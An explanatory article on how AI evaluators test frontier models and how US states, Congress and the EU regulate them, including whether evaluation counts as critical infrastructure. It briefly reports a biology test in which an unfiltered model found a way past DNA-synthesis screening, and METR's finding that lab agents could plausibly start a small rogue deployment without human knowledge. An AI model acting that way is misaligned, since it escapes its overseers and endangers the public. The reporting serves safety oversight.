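# Should AI evaluators be regulated like critical infrastructure? Models for overseeing independent evaluation bodies

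## What is AI measurement infrastructure, and who runs it?

AI evaluation means testing or examining an AI system to learn what it can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Researchers usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyze its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AI measurement infrastructure is what supports this work, including the tests, secret test items, the computing environments the tests run in, arrangements for access to models, standards for conducting and reporting evaluations, and the organizations that carry them out.

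Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use these measurements when deciding whether to release a model and with what protections. Corporate customers use them to choose between models. Yet a handful of small groups do much of the outside testing, as CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes. Governments have already had to decide whether power grids and payment systems are critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their loss would seriously harm security, the economy, public health or safety. The same question now arises for AI testing, along with what duties its operators should have if it qualifies.

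### One measurement from start to finish

In June 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of AI models, examined it before release and described the work in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The risk question was how much the model could help someone misuse biology. Evaluators can't test this directly, because they would have to give the model to would-be attackers, so they test narrower abilities that they can score.

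SecureBio used seven benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that allows comparison between models. Four covered knowledge, and three covered multi-step laboratory and computing work. SecureBio's own biologists also did open-ended questioning. One of the knowledge benchmarks, World-Class Bio, consists of open-ended questions about niche biology that only a handful of specialists in the world could answer. SecureBio grades open-ended answers against a rubric.

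Such a test loses its value if the questions leak, because a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model would then score well from memory. The second part of the infrastructure is a stock of protected test items. SecureBio keeps a "holdout" set of tasks that no outsider sees and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the other tasks. It also plants canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that help it find leaked copies. For the private tests it runs for developers, it withholds the solutions, and it reports only summary scores so that a company cannot tune a model to particular questions.

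The evaluation then required access to the model, which only OpenAI could provide. The company switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biological queries. It also supplied a "railfree" version, which lacked both those filters and the trained tendency to refuse. In one test, SecureBio asked for genetic sequences that would evade the screening tools of DNA synthesis companies. The launch version refused outright, but the railfree version reliably found a known, though inconvenient, way past one commercial screening algorithm. An evaluator with only the launch version would have learned little about what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

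The scored run needs a computing environment, meaning software that feeds tasks to the model, gives it tools and records what it does. SecureBio ran the model on World-Class Bio at least ten times. The model scored 68%, about nine percentage points above OpenAI's previous flagship and higher than any human expert in SecureBio's comparison. Evaluators can share a computing environment more easily than secret questions. METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, has open-sourced Hawk, its platform for running evaluations at large scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists at least one government unit among Hawk's intended users.

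SecureBio then published its own report, under a policy that lets developers ask for the removal of confidential business information but does not let them hide unfavorable findings. METR tested the same model that month, but under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post presenting the results (METR, 2026). Voluntary standards address some of these practices. AEF-1, from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for developers' own reports on chemical and biological testing, covering what the tests measure, how the testers ran them and how the results inform decisions.

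The last step is the decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties levels of capability to required safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated the GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity under this policy and added matching protections. SecureBio expected its analysis to help OpenAI reduce the risk of misuse, but OpenAI decided the classification. At the US government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, attributed the delay to officials' concern about cyber risk and pointed out that they had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release.

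Testing continued after GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release. SecureBio tested the model's biological safeguards with harmless, ambiguous and high-risk prompts. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models, and correctly answered 99% of the harmless ones.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

SecureBio conducted an evaluation. An AI audit instead checks whether a developer or system meets stated requirements, and the auditor draws on documents, staff and internal controls as well as tests. An audit of the same release might have checked whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it classified the model, and whether the promised safeguards were running. Illinois will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). MINT also reports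 that AVERI, an institute founded in January 2026 to develop such audits, holds that a credible audit depends on deep and secure access to information that developers do not publish.

Certification is a third party's written assurance that a product, process or organization meets stated requirements. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces one of the best-known certification systems to a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. The association became the first TÜV, and the inspection system that grew out of it now covers vehicle certification.

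AI models change often, unlike a boiler, whose certificate can hold for some time because the boiler stays much the same. The same model can also serve very different purposes. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that any finding about an AI system should cover only a specific version in a specific use, with a fresh review when the developer updates the model.

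Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory, certifier or inspector is competent to do a defined kind of work. For example, an accreditor examines the organization that certifies cars. A California law of September 2026 comes close to accreditation for AI by allowing a state agency to designate evaluators that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods.

People in the field also sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer tests its own product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested the model, concluded that it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework, and strengthened its protections as a result. A second-party assessment comes from a customer or someone else with a direct interest in using the product, such as a bank that tries a model on its own loan files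 before signing a contract. Kalkar and colleagues note that companies adopting AI rarely have the developer information that this testing requires. SecureBio's work was a third-party assessment because SecureBio neither made the model nor planned to buy it.

An independent evaluator can choose its methods, reach its conclusions and report them without undue influence from the developer. A third-party evaluator may lack this independence if the developer controls its access, fees or right to publish.

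### Who does the measuring in late 2026

Because developers hold the models, logs and data, they largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Outside evaluators generally work by invitation or under contract.

METR is the most prominent of them. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022 as the evaluation team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* credits it with the widely used finding that the length of task AI systems can complete on their own had doubled about every seven months over six years. More recent measurements show a faster pace. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.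 It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), though not to hide a large one from an active investigation.

METR has also grown quickly. In October 2024, its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a philanthropic initiative, METR's share of a roughly $38 million project with the research organization RAND. METR's *Updates* reports that by August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions on METR's tax filing for 2024. I would not read that as a simple fivefold increase, because the first figure covers six months of commitments and the second a year of contributions.

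Donors can spread a commitment over several years, and the award announced in 2024 was larger than all the contributions METR reported for that year.

METR's staff has grown more slowly than its funding. Business Standard, citing an earlier Business Insider report, put METR at around 35 employees, and CNBC reported fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Barnes told Business Insider that METR was short of talent rather than funds. At the time, it was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses substantial free access to their models.

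Apollo Research and Transluce are less prominent groups in the same field, which consists mostly of nonprofits. Apollo studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements to place assessors from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company. Goodfire analyzes the internal workings of models. Apollo's agreement provides for a team of six for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

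Commercial evaluators grow instead through payments from the developers whose models they test. Vals AI, founded in 2024, writes private tests of professional work in areas such as law, finance and software. Developers pay it for testing, and customers consult the results when choosing a model, according to Inc. Russia. The company grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, according to CNBC. Pulse 2.0 reports that it raised $40 million in August at a $400 million valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Accenture, a consulting firm far larger than Vals AI, entered the field through its AI business, Faculty, whose employees are to test safeguards and model behavior from inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for that work directly but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

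Governments also run evaluators. In the United States, the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models before release. It also published assessments until June 2026, when administration officials told it to stop while they carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order told security agencies and the Treasury to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). By October, the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White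 House*.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and also helps fund METR. A government that tests a model does not necessarily control its release. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim wrote about an earlier OpenAI model and objected that no frontier developer should decide whether its own model is safe enough.

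Public bodies also hire outside organizations to measure AI systems. The European Commission has hired a consortium led by the nonprofit FAR.AI to help it monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. Over three years, SecureBio, a consortium member, will supply existing tests, build new ones and compare AI performance with that of human experts.

Benchmark makers supply tests that other people run, and some are also evaluators. Scale AI, a data company, created Humanity's Last Exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and CAISI's predecessor chose it as a testing partner (Scale AI, *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*). The research group Epoch AI worked with METR to build MirrorCode, in which AI agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Current agents can finish some tasks that would take people weeks. At this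 pace, benchmarks quickly become outdated. Vals AI's chief executive, Krishnan (2026), wrote in *Series A* that models now master old benchmarks within months, and that investors have put trillions into producing intelligence but comparatively little into measuring it.

### Regulating developers and regulating evaluators

A law can regulate this system by placing duties on the companies that build AI or by setting conditions for the people who do the measuring. Illinois takes the first approach by requiring large developers to commission audits. California takes the second with its designation scheme and a separate register of AI auditors. A law can take one approach without the other. California's scheme, for example, does not require developers to use a designated evaluator.

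With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a rule for developers could have required OpenAI to provide the railfree model and enough time to test it. A rule for evaluators could have required SecureBio to show that World-Class Bio measures something relevant to biological misuse, that the test's secret questions were secure, and that SecureBio's funding left it free to publish a bad result.

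## What do current laws and bills require of AI evaluators?

Recent proposals to license private AI evaluators build on *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Under their proposal, a government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the license of any that failed.

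The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the license to prevent this, because a regulator that won clients by being lenient would miss the government's targets and lose its license, and with it all its business. This works only if the government can measure the outcomes it sets targets for. It can do so for car accidents because they are frequent, but it can't wait for several AI catastrophes to find out which regulator was careless.

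Hadfield and Clark proposed private regulators that would make rules for their clients and enforce them. Lawmakers have mostly taken up a narrower version, the independent verification organization (IVO), which is an evaluator that a government has licensed or designated as competent and independent. An IVO generally examines a company and reports what it finds, and some proposals don't require any company to hire one.

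### California's designation and registry

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version of the California bill that would have had the state attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models and decertified any that fell short. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the evidence showed otherwise. Legislators later dropped both the certification scheme and the presumption.

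Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more modest law on September 9, 2026. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write application requirements, criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The statute sets a deadline only for these rules, so California could meet it without designating any IVOs, although Kalkar and colleagues describe 2028 as the deadline for would-be IVOs to obtain their designation.

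An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it assesses in its operations and management. An IVO may charge that company "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The agency must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity when it writes the procedures for withdrawing a designation. Cybersecurity matters for an organization that holds secret test questions or confidential information about models.

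The law doesn't give an IVO the right to see a model, and it doesn't require anyone to publish an assessment. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, changes in its governance or funding, and changes to the information in its application, but it doesn't have to report what it found.

Hiring an IVO is voluntary, so the incentive comes mainly from customers, insurers and courts. If a person sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite a good audit as evidence of care, but the injured person could still win. The clause depends on the standard the auditor followed and doesn't mention IVO status, so an undesignated auditor's work might count too, which would weaken one reason to seek designation.

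A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A pure capability test, such as SecureBio's biology benchmarks, probably would not qualify as a covered audit.

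To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure, which must explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy or validity of its methods. The state does not test the auditor's competence. It issues a number and publishes the information with a notice that it does not endorse any auditor.

The conduct rules are more demanding. An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee alone does not count. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not negotiate for a job with the company while the audit is under way. An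 earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but that rule was removed.

The auditor gives its report to the audited company and must list in it any material gaps in its evidence or access. AB 1405 doesn't require the company to publish the report. Members of the public and the auditor's own staff can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants follow separate rules. If they comply with their own professional standards, the law treats them as meeting its independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This could make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market, even if they know little about frontier models.

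### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, does not set up a process for approving auditors. The law applies mainly to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From January 1, 2028, each must hire a third party to conduct an independent audit every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law requires a similar audit.

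The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits the audit to compliance with the section that contains the audit requirement, although law firms describe it as covering the whole act. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and avoid misleading statements about safety. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor does not have to check whether the developer has been reporting them.

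The developer chooses its auditor, subject to two independence conditions. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment, or its amount, depend on the results. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear, for example, whether free access to a company's models, which METR accepts from several developers, would count. The act also has no equivalent of California's 12-month rule for former employees. An audit firm could assign someone who had just left the developer, although the report would have to disclose any resulting conflict of interest.

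The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence the law requires.

Auditors must receive all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can make them read those materials on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking. The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

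Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer chooses the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the act again provides for a version "with redactions". The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to hold some, but it gives officials no explicit right to demand one. The attorney general might obtain a full report through an investigation or lawsuit, but an official who suspects that a company has hidden something in its redactions has no simple way to check.

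Illinois's AI safety law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including for failing to have the audit done, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). They add that the state passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, and a year before California's registry has to open. Developers will therefore have to choose their first auditors without the criteria or the registry.

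Connecticut is trying a small pilot instead. Its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organizations to verify that companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy, and a policy institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the results, according to a legislative analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The original law, SB 5, set a start date of July 1, 2027, according to a summary by BABL AI, an AI audit firm. A later bill, HB 5222, replaced those provisions with substantially similar ones, according to another analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, Kalkar and colleagues report. The pilot is unusual because it reaches beyond catastrophic risks to ordinary compliance.

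Virginia has commissioned a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be useful. An Ohio bill would have the attorney general issue voluntary licenses to IVOs and revoke the license of any IVO whose methods become obsolete.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with four cosponsors. It grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have made CAISI the main licensor of IVOs. The new bill would instead create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to fill that role.

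The bill contains separate systems for audits and IVO assessments. A "large" developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework. A developer counts as large if it has trained a frontier model and, over the past 36 months, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The audit rules resemble those in Illinois, including the ban on financial interests and on payments that depend on results, and the auditor needs no license. But the access clause is broader than the one in Illinois, covering staff and systems as well as documents.

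The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is unclear about whether the Under Secretary receives unredacted audit reports. One provision gives the Under Secretary a redacted audit report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version. Congress would need to reconcile the two provisions to avoid the problem in Illinois.

A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO's task is harder than the auditor's because a company could follow a bad framework perfectly. The IVO must judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's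 expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

This gives the bill a public outcome for private verifiers to meet, as Hadfield and Clark proposed, but the outcome is hard to measure. SecureBio can estimate how well a model answers questions about dangerous viruses. Weighing that risk against the model's benefits to medicine or the wider economy requires different evidence and a value judgment about how much danger the public should accept.

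Under the bill, assessment is continuous and the IVO decides how often to submit a report, but it must do so at least every six months. Summaries of the bill differ on this point. Kalkar and colleagues describe assessments every six months, while the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only "ongoing assessment". The IVO must also file an extra report within seven days of determining that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can order additional assessments at any time, including to check the IVO's work by reproducing or validating earlier findings.

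Each report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first. Within 14 days, the developer must tell the IVO what it has done or will do about any recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are adequate. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report within 30 days, and officials can obtain the full report and its supporting materials on request. The report must describe any important limits the developer placed on the IVO's access.

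An IVO that finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, first provisionally for up to 45 days and then by a renewable 90-day final order. The IVO itself can't stop a release. The bill's fines, up to $1 million per violation per day, apply to developers that fail to hire an IVO, deny it access or miss a required report. They don't clearly apply to a developer that rejects a recommendation, although the Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

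The licensing rules come closest to the regulatory markets model. The Under Secretary must revoke a license if technological change makes an IVO's methods obsolete, or if models that it verified turn out to have unacceptable risks. In the second case, an IVO can keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives it a strong reason to document the problems it finds.

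Fathom, the nonprofit that has led the campaign for IVOs, welcomed the bill. In Fathom's statement, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called for a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Yet an IVO would be largely immune from lawsuits if a catastrophic risk materialized in a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and they would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary to persuade small organizations to take on work with potentially enormous liability. But it leaves the loss of its license as the main threat to a careless IVO, and that threat depends on how closely the government supervises IVOs.

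Independence is another difficulty. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole, not just of one client. But very large developers must hire IVOs, so IVOs will depend on industry fees unless another arrangement emerges. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to settle how much industry money an IVO can take and still count as independent. The section on IVOs also leaves conflicts of interest to those regulations, without repeating the ban on results-based payment that applies to compliance auditors.

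The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report annually on the IVO market. The office would count the licensed organizations, assess whether they can meet demand, and identify barriers to entry and threats to independence. These reports would be useful because the duty to hire an IVO would take effect one year after the first IVO with capacity for clients was licensed, even if no others had been licensed by then.

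States could no longer set their own requirements for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the clause targets. As drafted, the ban has no delayed start, but federal audits would begin up to a year after enactment, so for a time neither states nor the federal government might require audits. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 appear more likely to survive because they regulate evaluators rather than developers.

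LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that two House committees received the bill on July 23, 2026, and lists no further action as of September 9. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

### Anthropic's draft and the September pledges

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would need no license under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only after convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could act first and defend the order in court later. Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft limits catastrophic risks to biological weapons, cyberattacks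 and loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Removing the license would let existing evaluators start work without waiting for a new federal office to approve them. But it would also remove the government's most direct way to exclude an incompetent or compromised evaluator.

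Anthropic and OpenAI had already voluntarily committed in September to placing outside evaluators within their companies, with privileges similar to employees' and access to models before deployment. OpenAI's November agreements with four outside groups followed from its commitment. A pledge can take effect much faster than a law, and an evaluator inside the company may see more than California's rules would entitle it to see. But the developers choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms. Kalkar and colleagues point to early disputes over publication and warn that such arrangements could make evaluation on the companies' terms seem normal.

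### The European code of practice

The European Union combines a binding law with a voluntary code. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US threshold. The Act doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help companies comply with the Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to use qualified independent external evaluators in addition to their own testers.

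There are two main exceptions. A developer can skip the external evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. The second exception reflects the shortage of qualified evaluators, but a company reluctant to undergo outside testing might also take advantage of it.

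Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. They don't need approval from a public authority, unlike the notified bodies that assess some regulated products in Europe. Under the code, an evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer does not control its conclusions. SB 813 uses very similar language but replaces the reference to financial dependence with its rule on market-rate fees.

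Following the code is a recognized way for signatories to show the Commission's AI Office that they comply with the AI Act. A company may instead refuse to sign and show compliance another way.

### The regimes compared

The table covers the enacted laws with settled terms, both parts of the FRONTIER Act and the European code.

| Regime | Who approves the evaluator? | Is its use mandatory? | Independence rule | Access | Publication | Legal effect |
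|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State agency; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | No | No operational or management dependence; fees cannot depend on results | No right of access | IVO reports on its methods and funding, not its findings | Audit is relevant in a lawsuit but not conclusive |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors register from 2029 | No, but covered auditors must register | No impairing interests or self-review; 12-month rule for former employees | No right of access; auditor must disclose gaps | Report goes to the audited company | State can remove an auditor for violations |
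| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; developer chooses | Yes, annually from 2028 for large developers | No financial interest either way; fees cannot depend on results | Materials reasonably necessary | Summary and redacted report | Fines for developers that skip the audit |
| FRONTIER Act audit (bill) | Nobody; developer chooses | Yes, annually for large developers | Same two tests as Illinois | Materials, records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Fines for developers |
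| FRONTIER Act IVO (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Yes, for very large developers; reports at least every six months | Independence from the AI industry; details left to regulations | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report; officials can get the full one | Fines for developers; referral can lead to an order restricting a model |
| EU code of practice | Nobody; developer applies the code's criteria | For signatories, with exceptions | No financial, operational or management dependence | Adequate access to the model and information | Summary where needed to assess or reduce risk | Helps show compliance with the AI Act |

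SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would have a different status under each regime. In California, SecureBio could apply for designation as an IVO and include its benchmarks in the application, but OpenAI could still release the model without it. In Illinois, the test could not replace the annual audit, because it measured what the model could do, not whether OpenAI had met its legal duties. In Europe, the test could serve as the external evaluation that the code calls for.

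Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed IVO could hire SecureBio as a subcontractor for the biology portion of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole. SecureBio would have to meet the same requirements on conflicts of interest, staff qualifications and confidentiality as the IVO. This would let small specialist groups contribute without building a full auditing practice, but they would need to show that their other work for developers did not compromise them.

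## Does AI evaluation meet the legal tests for critical infrastructure?

The laws and bills described so far mostly address whether an evaluator is competent and independent, but a critical infrastructure designation depends on how much harm would follow if the evaluator stopped working. A badly run water utility is still critical infrastructure because a city needs its water.

### The definitions

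Congress wrote the main US definition in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. Under the U.S. Code, critical infrastructure means physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital" to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Presidents have since divided critical infrastructure into sectors, currently 16, from dams to information technology. Each sector has a lead agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

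The EU has two relevant directives, both from 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers "essential services", meaning those crucial to society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. A member state must identify an organization as a critical entity if it provides such a service there, in one of 11 listed sectors, and an incident would cause significant disruption. Governments must consider how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it and what alternatives exist. The second directive, NIS2, covers cybersecurity and applies more automatically, to most organizations of medium size or larger in 18 sectors. Neither directive lists AI evaluation. NIS2 does list research organizations that aim to exploit their results commercially, so it might cover a larger commercial evaluator in Europe, but only as an applied research firm.

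The British definition of critical infrastructure comes from government policy rather than statute. It covers facilities, systems, processes and essential workers whose "loss or compromise" could do major damage to essential services or significantly affect national security, defense or the functioning of the state. It refers to the integrity of services as well as their availability. The government classed data centers as critical infrastructure in September 2024.

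The American phrase "incapacity or destruction" describes what can happen to a power station, but an evaluator can also fail while appearing to work normally, by producing wrong scores that people believe. The British definition covers that kind of failure more clearly than the American one. So does CISA's list of 55 "national critical functions", which the agency defines by the effects of their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction".

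No government appears to have designated AI evaluators as critical infrastructure. SC Media's September 2026 commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* noted that the United States had not designated AI at all.

### Are evaluators a coherent sector?

The Department of Homeland Security (2023) has published a framework of five questions for deciding whether to add a critical infrastructure sector. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) condenses them to four: whether a coherent group of assets or organizations provides a common function, whether its disruption would be debilitating, whether existing rules leave some of the group's risks unmanaged, and whether its members would gain from coordination. The department calls the process a deliberation and "not a fixed algorithm", but it would recommend a new sector if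 the answer to every question was yes.

AI evaluators share a function, since they all produce measurements that other people use to make decisions about AI systems, but the organizations otherwise have little in common. METR takes no payment from developers, Vals AI sells them tests, and CAISI is a government office. Developers also do much of the testing themselves, so a sector that excluded them would miss a large part of the function, while including them would make the sector hard to separate from the AI industry as a whole. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field of independent evaluation as growing but still young.

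Evaluators would fit more easily inside an existing sector. Elections, for example, are a subsector of government facilities. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, said that CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could presumably use this power to add a few evaluators to the information technology sector without asking the president to create a new one.

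### Sixty days without evaluators

Suppose that METR, Apollo, SecureBio and CAISI all stopped work for 60 days. As a public body, CAISI could face an interruption that long. MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, which CAISI is not part of, recently went through a 76-day shutdown.

Most users of evaluations could wait out a 60-day gap in service. A bank choosing between models could keep its current one or rely on older results. Illinois will require an audit once a year, so an auditor could usually start two months late. Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have to report at least every six months, so the gap would matter only if a deadline fell within it. The European code already makes an exception for developers that can't find a qualified outside evaluator.

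A developer about to release a model would have a harder choice. Jake Taylor, who helped establish the US government's AI testing effort in 2023, describes a development process that ships every six months (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Sixty days is a third of that cycle, and a company that waited would risk losing ground to competitors. Some would probably release the model after only their own tests. Government officials might also be unable to wait. Taylor notes that Executive Order 14409 uses a classified cyber benchmark to define which models count as "covered frontier models". If the people who run that benchmark stopped work, officials might not know which new models the order covered.

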